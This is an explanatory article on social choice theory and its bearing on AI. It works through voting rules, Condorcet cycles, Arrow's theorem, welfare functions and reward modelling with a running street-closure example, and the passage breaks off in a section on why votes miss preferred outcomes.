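# How AI could find outcomes that groups prefer, and what social choice theory says about the limits

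## What does it mean for an outcome to be best for a group?

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It covers elections, committees and juries, as well as the ranking of policies by how well off they leave everyone. Two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, pioneered it and disagreed about how to count votes. The American economist Kenneth Arrow established the modern theory in 1951.

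AI researchers have taken up this question for two reasons. AI systems can draft proposals, summarise opinion and bargain for groups whose members want different things. The companies that build these systems also train them on the judgements of many people, who often disagree, so the training has to settle those disagreements. In both cases, someone has to say what makes one outcome better for a group than another, and there are several conflicting answers.

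### One town, three winners

Suppose a town of 100 residents has to decide about its main street. Option A keeps the street open to cars, option B closes it to cars at weekends, and option C closes it to cars for good. Social choice theorists call such options alternatives. The residents rank them like this:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
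| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

A preference profile is the full list of everyone's rankings. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns a profile into a group choice or a group ranking. Three voters choosing between two options can vote in eight different ways, and if each pattern of votes may lead to either option or to a tie, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses this kind of count to show why a group needs reasons for picking one. Those reasons are harder to find with three or more options, but with two there is a good case for majority rule. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that accepts every pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively when voters change their minds.

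Here is what four familiar rules do with the town's profile.

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 40, C 35, B 25 | A |
| Runoff | C 60, A 40 | C |
| Pairwise majority | B beats A 60 to 40 and C 65 to 35 | B |
| Borda | B 125, C 95, A 80 | B |

Under plurality, each resident names one favourite and the option with the most votes wins. A runoff holds a second vote between the top two, A and C. The 25 residents who wanted weekend closing prefer full closure to none, so C wins. Instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes each round, has the same result here. Pairwise majority compares the options two at a time. An option that beats every other is called the Condorcet winner, and here that is B. The Borda count gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it, added up over all voters. With three options, a first place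 is worth two points, a second place one and a last place nothing, so B scores 40 + 35 + 50 = 125.

All these counts use the same honest votes, but the rules differ in how much of the residents' rankings they use. Plurality counts only first choices, so A can win even though 60 residents rank it last and it loses to both rivals head to head. The runoff uses more of the rankings, but it eliminates B before comparing it with C.

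So B looks like the right answer, and in this profile it has a strong case. But Condorcet's method and Borda's can disagree with each other too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* works through an election with 21 voters and four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Candidate C is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 11 to 10. Yet B has the higher Borda score, 44 to 38, largely because all 21 voters rank B above D while only 14 rank C above D. Which candidate is better for the group depends on whether we count the contests each one wins or the size of the margins. A majority would vote to replace B with C, which is an argument for C. But B's one-vote loss seems minor given its broader support otherwise.

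The case for Borda looks weaker if D is removed from the same ballots. No voter ranks D first and every voter ranks D below B, yet without D the Borda scores become C 24, B 23 and A 16, and the winner changes from B to C. Defenders of Borda can reply that D's presence gave some information about how far apart voters placed the other candidates. It is hard to tell from a ranking alone whether its gaps carry that information, and scholars still disagree about which candidate should win.

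*Voting Rules*, Harvard lecture notes by Procaccia and Singh (2026), gives an example in which 100 voters rank five alternatives and plurality, Borda, instant runoff and the Condorcet criterion each produce a different winner. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, treats choosing a method as a value judgement. That seems right, at least when methods disagree like this, because no further fact about the voters' rankings would settle which method to use.

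### When majorities go round in a circle

The Condorcet winner has another problem, which is that it may not exist. Change the residents' views a little:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | A | B | C |
| 33 | B | C | A |
| 32 | C | A | B |

The 32 residents in the last row want the street closed for good, and failing that would rather leave it alone than have rules that change every Saturday. Every ranking in the table is sensible, but together they form a Condorcet cycle, in which 67 residents prefer A to B, 68 prefer B to C, and 65 prefer C to A. Whatever the town picks, there is another option that about two thirds of the residents prefer.

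If the town tries to break this cycle by voting in stages, the winner depends on the order of the votes. If A faces B first, A wins that vote but then loses to C. If B faces C first, A wins in the end, and if C faces A first, B does. Whoever sets the order can therefore decide which street plan wins. The Borda count does produce a winner, but only narrowly, with A scoring 102, B 101 and C 97.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that if every possible profile is equally likely, cycles become more common as the numbers of voters and alternatives grow, and should be probable in large electorates. But real opinions aren't spread evenly over all possible rankings, and even small systematic departures from an even spread can make cycles much rarer, so we shouldn't assume that cycles are normal in democratic politics. They do show that sometimes there is no outcome that counts as what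 the majority wants. Arrow's theorem extends this difficulty from majority voting to every rule that works from rankings and meets a short list of reasonable conditions.

### How much people care

Rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the original profile, B won on both pairwise majority and Borda. But suppose the 40 residents who want cars on the street are shopkeepers who expect to lose their livelihoods otherwise. They get a benefit of 10 from A, 1 from B and 0 from C, while everyone else gets 2, 1 and 0 from their first, second and third choices. The total benefit is then 400 for A, 125 for B and 95 for C. A comes out far ahead, even though the rankings haven't changed and 60 residents still rank it last.

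If the shopkeepers' numbers had been 2, 1 and 0 like everyone else's, the totals would have been 80, 125 and 95, which are the Borda scores. Borda therefore gives the same result as adding up benefits when each step down a ranking reduces every person's benefit by the same amount. When the steps differ, Borda can choose an outcome with a much lower total benefit.

Economists have long disputed whether numbers like the shopkeepers' 10 mean anything. Arrow thought that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", which implies that it makes no sense to say one resident's loss is bigger than another's gain. Amartya Sen, another economist, argued that a planner who wants to rank outcomes by welfare may be justified in using more than people's rankings of them. Comparing welfare across people is hard if welfare is a private feeling and easier if it is something like income or access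 to basic goods, though income may not be what the group cares about.

If the comparison is possible, one still has to decide how to combine the numbers. A formula that does this is called a welfare function. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of everyone's benefits. Egalitarian or maximin welfare, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, is the benefit to the worst-off person. Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the product of everyone's benefits.

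One outcome might give all 100 residents a benefit of 2, while another gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. A third outcome, which gives half of them 5 and the other half 1, helps show how the product of the benefits differs from the minimum, because it has a higher product than the first outcome but a lower minimum.

| Welfare function | Everyone gets 2 | Half get 3, half get 1 | Half get 5, half get 1 |
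|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, whole town | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Product, one person from each half | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Minimum | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The equal outcome and the 3-and-1 outcome have the same sum, but the equal outcome has a higher product and a higher minimum. (For the whole town the products are 4⁵⁰ and 3⁵⁰, so the order is the same as for the pair.) If the lucky half gets 5 instead of 3, the unequal outcome has a higher sum and product. The equal outcome still has a higher minimum, and would even if the lucky half got a million. The product is between the other two measures because it penalises inequality, but a large enough gain to some people can outweigh the penalty.

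The formulas also need different information. For the sum, a unit of benefit has to mean the same for everybody, because a resident who reports on a scale ten times as large as her neighbours' can swing the total by herself. For the minimum, it has to be meaningful to compare who is worse off. The product doesn't need a common unit, since multiplying one resident's numbers by ten multiplies the product for every outcome by ten and doesn't change how the outcomes rank. But it needs a meaningful zero, because a single person with a benefit of 0 makes the whole product 0, however well the other 99 do.

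Identifying a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, requires none of this. Moving from an outcome where everyone gets 1 to the one where half get 3 and half get 1 is an example. Comparing only the minimum misses this improvement, because the worst-off person still gets 1. Theorists fix this by breaking ties with the next-worst-off person. In the 21-voter election above, replacing D with B would also be a Pareto improvement.

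Nobody has grounds to object to a Pareto improvement, but often none is available. In the town, each of A, B and C is somebody's first choice, so any move from one to another leaves some residents worse off, and the Pareto test can't rank the three. Unanimous preference is also not always a reliable guide to what is good for a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of two men who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. They agree to the duel only because they disagree about who is likely to win, so it would be odd to conclude that the duel is good for them.

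### Finding options and choosing among them

So far we have taken the options as given. Suppose somebody in the town suggests option D, closing the street during the day and building a car park behind the shops, which was not on the ballot. Every resident ranks D second, after their own favourite.

In the first profile, D beats A by 60 to 40, B by 75 to 25 and C by 65 to 35. Everyone ranks D second, so the only residents who prefer a rival to D are those who rank that rival first. D therefore beats any rival that fewer than half of the residents rank first. The same is true in the cyclic profile, where D beats A by 65 to 35, B by 67 to 33 and C by 68 to 32. A, B and C still form a cycle, but it no longer affects which option wins.

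No aggregation rule could have produced D from the original ballots, because a rule only picks from or ranks the alternatives it is given. Coming up with alternatives that the group might like better is a separate task, called search. Classical social choice theory is almost entirely about aggregation, which means choosing among the alternatives already available.

Finding a good option doesn't guarantee that the group will choose it. D has no first-place votes, so A still wins under plurality with 40. In a runoff, D is eliminated first and C wins as before. Under Borda, D wins with 200, ahead of B with 150, C with 130 and A with 120. A town that works hard to find a compromise and then votes by plurality has wasted its effort. D is also not a Pareto improvement on any other option. Moving from A to D, for example, would make the 40 residents who wanted A worse off. To say that D is better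 for the group, one must already accept some standard, such as pairwise majority.

*Generative Social Choice* (2023) uses the 2016 Brexit referendum as its example of a missing option. Voters could choose only the status quo or a clean break with the European Union, even though an intermediate option might have had much wider support. Participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on public spending, has a similar limit, because voters can only combine projects that someone has already proposed.

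Searching for new options is difficult because one has to guess how people would rank options they have never seen, and ballots can't supply that information. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it can write text by predicting one piece of a word after another. *Generative Social Choice* argues that such models can help by writing options that nobody anticipated, and by estimating people's views of a new option from what they say they want in ordinary sentences. These estimates may be wrong, in which case the model has found a compromise between views that people don't hold.

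The search also needs a target, which a welfare function can supply. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a system that builds a statement piece by piece, treating each piece as a small public decision. It looks for wording that scores well on either Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, or the utility of the worst-off person. These two measures could well lead to different texts, so choosing between them is a value judgement made before anyone votes.

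### Cooperative AI

Cooperative AI is research on AI that helps people, institutions and machines reach outcomes that are better for all of them. The name and the programme come from researchers at Oxford, the AI company DeepMind and the University of Waterloo. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out the programme for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2021, Dafoe and five co-authors made the case for it to a general scientific audience in *Nature*, according to the University of Waterloo.

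Part of their complaint was that AI research had focused on the wrong games. In chess, Go and two-player poker, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues examined the citations in research papers on interacting agents, using keywords as a rough guide. Around 10 to 15 per cent of these citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics. They also point to a standard catalogue of 144 simple two-player games, the overwhelming majority of which involve some common interest. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to find an option D, although a count of possible games can't show how often each kind occurs in life. Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is also rare in the real world, but they didn't measure this.

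The programme covers more than search and aggregation, because people may know of an outcome that everyone prefers and still not reach it. They may misunderstand one another, be unable to communicate, or not trust each other to keep promises. Dafoe and colleagues list four things that cooperation may need: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, which include voting rules. Conitzer (2024), in *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI*, gives an example of what can go wrong without them. Two AI agents each have goals that differ only slightly from humanity's. When each acts on its own goals, the only stable result of the game is terrible for both agents and for humanity.

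Better cooperation among some people can hurt those outside the group, as when firms agree to keep prices high. Whether an outcome is better for everyone therefore depends a good deal on who is counted as part of the group.

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish cooperation, their subject, from AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. They describe alignment as vertical, between a person in charge and a machine, and cooperation as horizontal, between parties whose preferences all count. The distinction is useful, but the way companies train language models blurs it.

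A language model trained only to predict text isn't yet a good assistant. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers by how much people would like them. In the usual version, the difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers one to the other. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent, and if one answer scores 1 point higher, the chance that a person prefers it is about 73 per cent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

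Reward modelling makes sense if people broadly agree and their occasional differences are mistakes. But suppose 60 annotators prefer one answer and 40 prefer the other because they hold different values. A reward model fitted to that pair alone scores the majority's answer about 0.4 higher, and that number doesn't show that the annotators' values differ. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that reward modelling under real disagreement is a form of preference aggregation, and that under idealised conditions it ranks answers by their Borda scores.

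## What do the impossibility theorems rule out, and what do they leave open?

Pairwise majority voting can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A Borda count can change its winner when a candidate who had no chance of winning drops out. In 1951, Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid both faults. He listed conditions that a good rule should meet and proved that no rule meets them all if there are three or more alternatives.

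### Arrow's conditions

The notation x Rᵢ y means that person i likes x at least as much as y, and x Pᵢ y means that she strictly prefers x. Without the subscript, R and P stand for the group's ranking, which the rule produces from the profile (R₁, …, Rₙ). A star marks the rankings in a second profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
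|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every possible profile. | The rule covers every list (R₁, …, Rₙ) of rankings. |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. | For all x, y and z: x R y or y R x; and if x R y and y R z, then x R z. |
| Weak Pareto | If everybody prefers x to y, the group does too. | If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y. |
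| Non-dictatorship | Nobody gets their way on every pair in every profile. | There is no i for whom x Pᵢ y implies x P y for all x and y in every profile. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y. | If Rᵢ and Rᵢ* agree on x and y for every i, then R and R* agree on x and y. |

Unrestricted domain is a demanding condition even for a tiny group. There are 13 ways to rank three alternatives if ties count, so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles, and the rule must produce a result for each. Arrow imposed the condition because people choose a rule before they know what everybody will want.

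Independence is the hardest of the five to grasp. Suppose some residents of the town change their minds about closing the street for good (option C), but nobody changes how they rank leaving it open (A) against closing it at weekends (B). Independence then requires the group's ranking of A and B to stay the same.

Arrow called these conditions value judgements and didn't regard them as obvious truths. He accepted that for some decisions a rule needn't meet all of them.

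### Why no rule meets all five

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) proves the theorem by finding one voter whose ballot has an unusually large effect. Suppose the town's 100 residents use a rule that meets every condition except perhaps non-dictatorship.

1. If every resident ranks B either first or last, the group must also rank B first or last. Suppose instead that the group put A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. Now let every resident move C above A. Each of them has B at one end of her ranking, so she can do this without changing how she compares B with A or with C. By independence, the group still puts A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, so it puts A at least as high as C. But everybody now prefers C to A, so by weak Pareto the group must prefer C. That is a contradiction.

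2. Start with B last on all 100 ballots, so that the group ranks it last too. Then move B from last place to first, one ballot at a time. By the end B is first on every ballot and the group ranks it first. Some resident, whom we can call Nina, must therefore be the one whose ballot first lifts B off the bottom of the group's ranking. Every ballot has B at one end, so by step 1 B jumps straight from the bottom to the top.

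3. Nina decides between A and C. Let her rank A, B, C. Let everybody else order A and C however they like, keeping B at the end where it was when Nina moved it. Between A and B, the residents now divide exactly as they did just before the jump, when the group ranked B last, so the group prefers A to B. Between B and C, they divide as they did just after the jump, so the group prefers B to C. The group must then prefer A to C, whatever the other 99 residents think about that pair. The same argument with A and C swapped shows that Nina also gets her way when she prefers C.

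4. This leaves the pairs that include B. Run the whole argument again, moving C up the ballots instead of B, and it produces a resident who decides between A and B. That resident has to be Nina, because her ballot alone changed the group's ranking of A and B at the jump, which couldn't happen if somebody else dictated that pair. Moving A up the ballots gives the same result for B and C.

So Nina is a dictator. The proof relies mostly on independence, which lets us carry a result about two options from one profile to another whenever each voter ranks those two the same way in both.

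### What each familiar rule gives up

In the town's cyclic profile, 35 residents rank A over B over C, 33 rank B over C over A, and the remaining 32 rank C over A over B.

| Rule | Group ranking | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | A over B, B over C, C over A | Social ordering |
| Borda | A, B, C | Independence |
| Instant runoff | A, B, C | Independence |
| Plurality | A, B, C | Independence and weak Pareto |
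| One named resident decides | That resident's ranking | Non-dictatorship |
| The town charter fixes a ranking | The same ranking every time | Weak Pareto |

To see the failures of independence, suppose three of the residents who rank A, B, C switch to C, A, B. All three still prefer A to B, but under plurality A falls from 35 votes to 32, behind B's 33. The same three ballots also change the winner of the instant runoff from A to B. Before the switch, C dropped out and A beat B by 67 to 33, but now A drops out and B beats C by 65 to 35.

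If six of the residents who rank B, C, A in the original profile switch to C, B, A, the Borda scores change from A 102, B 101 and C 97 to A 102, B 95 and C 103. C overtakes A, although no resident changed their ranking of A relative to C.

Plurality also fails weak Pareto if we use it to rank the options. If all 100 residents rank A first, B second and C third, then B and C tie with no votes each, even though everybody prefers B to C.

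Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that a similar theorem holds for rules that only pick winners, so it doesn't help much if the town can do without a full ranking. Relaxing social ordering doesn't help much either. Sen found that the other four conditions can all hold if the group's strict preferences must be transitive but its ties needn't be. Allan Gibbard then showed that every rule of this kind creates an oligarchy, a set of people who get their way when they agree and each of whom can veto any strict preference. If all 100 residents belong to the oligarchy, the three street plans in the cyclic profile tie.

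### Consistent judges, inconsistent court

Groups also have trouble combining beliefs. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes him liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
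| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager analysed cases like this in 1986. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit generalised the problem, known as the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that no rule can handle every combination of consistent individual judgements, treat all judges alike, give the same result on any proposition for the same pattern of votes, and always produce complete and consistent group judgements.

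The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises and deducing the verdict, but then the defendant is liable although two of the three judges think he isn't. If it votes only on the verdict, he is not liable, but the court has no agreed reasons to publish. Conitzer and colleagues mention that the same problem could arise when developers train AI systems on human judgements. If a developer polled the public on a general principle, on the facts of a case and on what the model should do in that case, the three majority answers could contradict each other even if each respondent's answers were consistent.

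### Adding up benefits

The economist John Harsanyi reached a much more positive result in 1955 by starting from richer information than rankings. He assumed that people have preferences among gambles, such as an even chance of A or C, and that these preferences obey the standard axioms of expected utility. It is then possible to give each person a utility function uᵢ such that she prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility. Harsanyi also assumed that the group's preferences obey the same axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. It follows that the group's utility W must be a weighted sum:

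W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + a constant

If the group is indifferent whenever everybody is, the group's utility W can depend only on the list of individual utilities. An even gamble between two options gives each person the average of her utilities for those options, and it must do the same for the group. Only weighted sums plus a constant preserve averages in this way, so W must have that form. If the group also follows any unanimous preference, none of the weights has to be negative.

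Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights for adding up people's utilities. If option x gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0, while option y gives Ann 0 and Ben 0.5, then with equal weights x wins by 1 to 0.5. If we multiply all of Ben's utilities by ten, y wins by 5 to 1. Nothing about Ben has changed, because he would still make all the same choices, including choices among gambles. We could make x win again by cutting his weight to a tenth, but we can't determine from his choices whether we should.

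A natural fix is to rescale everyone's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. In this example, x and y then tie at 1 each. But adding an option z that gives Ann 0 and Ben −0.5 changes the result. Ben's scale now runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so x is halfway up it, and x beats y by 1.5 to 1. Adding z breaks the tie even though Ben ranks z last and Ann likes it no better than y. The fix therefore makes the ranking of x and y depend on other options again, which Arrow's independence condition rules out.

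Sen made the difficulty precise in 1970 by replacing rankings with utility functions and requiring a rule to give the same group ranking for any two profiles that carry the same information. If Ann's units of utility can't be meaningfully compared with Ben's, rescaling either person's utilities doesn't change the information, so the group ranking mustn't change either. Sen proved that an impossibility like Arrow's then returns. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, measuring how strongly each person feels isn't enough to avoid it, and we also need to compare those strengths between people.

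Sen and the economist Peter Diamond raised two further objections to Harsanyi. Sen argued that a number worked out from a person's choices among gambles partly reflects her attitude to risk, so it may be a poor measure of how well off she is. Diamond objected that a weighted sum can't value fairness in how a decision is made. If Ann and Ben need a medicine equally and there is only one dose, tossing a coin has the same expected sum as giving the dose to Ann, but many people think the coin toss is better.

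Neither objection shows that comparisons between people are impossible. We make them all the time, for instance when we give up a seat to someone on crutches. But they rest on judgements about what matters in a life, which the person or company setting the weights has to make and defend.

### When opinions fall on a line

Comparing people's benefits is one way out of Arrow's theorem. Another is to drop unrestricted domain, because real people may never produce the profiles that cause trouble. The economist Duncan Black identified the most important case in 1948. In this case, the options lie along a line, such as A, B, C in order of how much of the street they close. A resident's ranking is single-peaked if she has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. A profile is single-peaked if everyone's ranking is single-peaked on the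 same line.

Black proved that with an odd number of voters and a single-peaked profile, pairwise majority always gives a proper ranking. The top option is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many favourites on one side of hers as on the other. The town's first profile shows how this works. The 40 residents who wanted A, the 25 who wanted B and the 35 who wanted C all fit the line. Count along it to the middle and you reach the B group, and B was indeed the Condorcet winner. (With an even number of voters, ties can spoil the result. One repair is to add a fixed "phantom" ballot that makes the number odd.)

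No ordering of the options along a line makes the cyclic profile single-peaked, as Morreau (2014) observes of the three-person version in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. Whichever option we put in the middle, some residents rank it last, which nobody with single-peaked preferences would do.

This solution depends on people having suitable preferences, which nobody can order them to have. Even a small change in the shape the options lie on matters. If a factory is choosing a starting time for a shift, the options lie on a circle, because midnight is next to both 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) reports that preferences that are single-peaked on a circle can produce every possible pattern of pairwise majorities, including cycles.

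Some political theorists hope that discussion can lead people to judge the options along a single line. People who talk about energy policy, for example, may come to see it as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness, with coal at one end, wind power at the other and gas in between. They can still disagree about which is best, but they agree on what the disagreement is about, which List calls meta-agreement.

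*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea with data from nine Deliberative Polls. In these events, organisers survey a random sample of the public, send the participants balanced briefing papers, bring them together for a weekend of moderated small groups and questions to experts, and then survey them again. The polls covered thirteen issues, nine of them about electricity in Texas. For each issue, List and colleagues found the line that fitted the largest share of participants and recorded that share.

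That share rose by 10 percentage points on average. The largest rise, from 52 to 80 per cent, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue. Agreement on first choices fell on nine of the thirteen issues, so participants weren't simply coming to want the same thing. Learning also seems to have mattered. On the ten issues with a usable knowledge test, the share rose by 15 points among those who knew more at the end and by 5 among the rest. In New Haven, half of the participants discussed tax sharing first and half second, and most or all of the rise in each half came during its discussion of that issue. The briefing papers alone are therefore unlikely to have caused the rise.

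But on the three most prominent issues, Australia's head of state, the British monarchy and New Haven's airport, the average change was about zero. List and colleagues suggest that opinion started close to a line because the public had already discussed these issues. The starting average was 75 per cent, but with three options and no ties, some line always fits at least two thirds of any group. Even the town's cyclic profile scores 68 per cent. After adjusting for this, List and colleagues still find that opinion on the prominent issues started closest to a line, but only by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three issues are too few to show why discussion had no effect on them.

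All thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the discussion, so the polls contain no case in which talking removed a cycle at the top. They do show that discussion can make cycles less likely, at least on less familiar issues. But in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) simulated deliberation and found that it tended to create incoherent group preferences when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions. A simulation is weaker evidence than polls of real people, but strong bias is common enough in politics that we shouldn't assume discussion always helps.

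### Other ways out and what they cost

Voters could grade the options instead of ranking them. Suppose each resident calls each plan good, acceptable or bad, and the town orders the plans by their median grades. With an odd number of voters, this method meets all five of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. Arrow's framework excludes grades, and he acknowledged in a 2012 interview that they change the nature of voting. Grades don't require numerical units, but the words must mean roughly the same thing to everyone. If one resident's "acceptable" is another's "good" and we can't tell, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a similar impossibility result applies.

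A rule can also produce a lottery over outcomes. The simplest method draws one resident's ballot at random and adopts her ranking. In the cyclic profile, A wins with a probability of 35 per cent, B with 33 and C with 32. The result is always a ranking, it respects unanimity, and the chance that A comes above B depends only on how people rank those two. No resident is a dictator in advance, but the one whose ballot is drawn decides the whole ranking. In the town's first profile, this method would give A a 40 per cent chance of winning even though 60 residents rank it last. More refined methods such as maximal lotteries set the odds from the pairwise majorities. Conitzer and colleagues think that randomness may suit language models, which already vary their answers, because always giving the same answer to a controversial question leaves out considerations on one side. But a town decides only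 once whether to build a car park, so it can't vary its answer in this way, and some chatbot users might dislike getting a different view from the one their neighbour got.

Most practical voting rules give up independence. Conitzer and colleagues say the general lesson of the work that followed Arrow is that, if all we have is rankings, we must weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. There is a good argument that we lose little by doing so. The political scientist Gerry Mackie gives the example of the 2000 American presidential election. Under independence, the ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore can't depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, which seems right. But it also can't depend on what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and whom most people would call a relevant alternative.

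Borda satisfies a weaker version of independence, which Stanford's chapter describes. If every voter keeps two options in the same order, with the same number of other options between them, the winner can't switch from one of the two to the other. This version treats the number of options a voter ranks between the two as a clue to how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. The clue can mislead if somebody adds several near-copies of the same option that voters rank between the two.

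Giving up independence also leaves many rules to choose from, and they can pick different winners, as they did in the town's first profile. All these rules give voters reasons to misreport their rankings in some profiles. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that this is true of any non-dictatorial rule that picks a single winner when three or more options can win.

Finally, a group can settle for an approximate guarantee. A resident who ranks A, B and C can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so 100 residents supply at most 200 votes across the three contests. At least one of the three majorities must therefore be 66 or smaller. In the town, the majorities are 67, 68 and 65. If the town requires 67 votes to overturn a plan, some plan will always survive, and here it is A, which loses to C by only 65 to 35. The drawback is that 65 residents have to live with a plan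 they like less than C. More options make this worse, since with ten the town would need a threshold above 90 votes for the same guarantee. Computer scientists take a similar approach to total benefit, looking for rules that never fall too far short of the best attainable total. They call the worst-case shortfall distortion.

### Can AI be aligned with a whole society?

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that Arrow's theorem undermines the idea of government by the will of the people. Mishra made a similar argument about AI in a 2023 preprint. According to the student essay *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, Mishra uses Arrow's theorem and Sen's liberal paradox, a related result about private choices, to argue that RLHF can't align an AI system with everybody. He recommends that developers build smaller models for groups of users with similar values.

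This claim goes further than Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule can meet all five of its conditions on every possible profile of preferences. A reward model scores each answer, so it always produces a ranking. Under the idealised conditions in which that ranking matches Borda's, it fails only the independence condition, and no annotator is a dictator. Someone might think Borda is a poor way to settle moral disagreements, but that is an objection to Borda, and anyone making it would need to show that another available rule is better.

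Mishra's remedy of smaller groups with similar values doesn't follow either. Arrow's theorem already applies to three people and three options, so making the group smaller doesn't avoid it. Similar values would help, but only by limiting which combinations of preferences can arise, and they could do that in a large group too.

The essay contrasts Mishra with Korinek and Balwit, who wrote in 2024 that Arrow's theorem is no reason to abandon aligning AI with society. They propose that AI systems follow the preferences that nearly everybody shares, such as avoiding loss of life and harmful discrimination, and fall back on fundamental rights where society is divided. The resulting ranking is incomplete, but few people would dispute it. This approach seems sensible for preventing disasters, but it is much less useful for deciding what a chatbot should tell people about abortion, where the dispute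 is partly about which rights people have. Mishra is right that somebody must decide how to settle such cases, and that no rule can settle them while meeting all of Arrow's conditions.

Even an AI that understood what everybody wants would not escape Arrow's theorem, because the theorem already assumes that the rule has everyone's complete and accurate ranking. The proof also places no limit on computing power, so it applies even to a superintelligence. Any system that turns rankings of three or more options into a group ranking must fail at least one of the five conditions.

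A capable AI could still help by changing the inputs to the rule. It might learn how strongly people feel, though no amount of data on Ben's choices would show whether his utilities should count as 0.5 or 5. It might also suggest a new option, like the daytime closure that beat A, B and C even when those three formed a cycle. Such an option would often help a great deal, but one may not exist.

*Social preferences are constructed, not aggregated*, a blog post that doesn't discuss AI, makes what may be the best argument that Arrow's framework misses the point. It argues that a group's preferences arise from its members' interactions. For example, two people about to collide in a corridor each step to the right, though neither preferred the right beforehand. The Deliberative Polls offer some support for this, since the Condorcet winner changed on eight of the thirteen issues. But the corridor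 is an easy case because neither person cares which side they take. In the post's other example, Alice wants hamburgers, Bob wants pizza and Charles wants hot dogs. They might well agree on lunch after talking, but a different conversation could have led them to a different lunch. If an AI runs the conversation, its designers have some influence over which preferences the group ends up with, much as whoever sets the order of votes can decide the winner of a cycle.

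## Why do votes, markets and platforms miss outcomes that people would prefer?

Real institutions rarely have the complete rankings that Arrow's theorem assumes. A voter marks one party on a ballot, a shopper buys something or doesn't, and someone scrolling a feed lingers on one post and skips the next. Each signal leaves out much of what the person wants. Even when people know exactly what they want, they can get stuck in a situation most of them would like to leave.

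### One vote for many issues

Suppose five people vote for party X or party Y. The parties disagree about taxes, housing and transport, and each voter picks the party she agrees with on more issues.

| Voter | Taxes | Housing | Transport | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Y | Y |
| 2 | Y | X | Y | Y |
| 3 | Y | Y | X | Y |
| 4 | X | X | X | X |
| 5 | X | X | X | X |
| Majority | X, 3 to 2 | X, 3 to 2 | X, 3 to 2 | Y, 3 to 2 |

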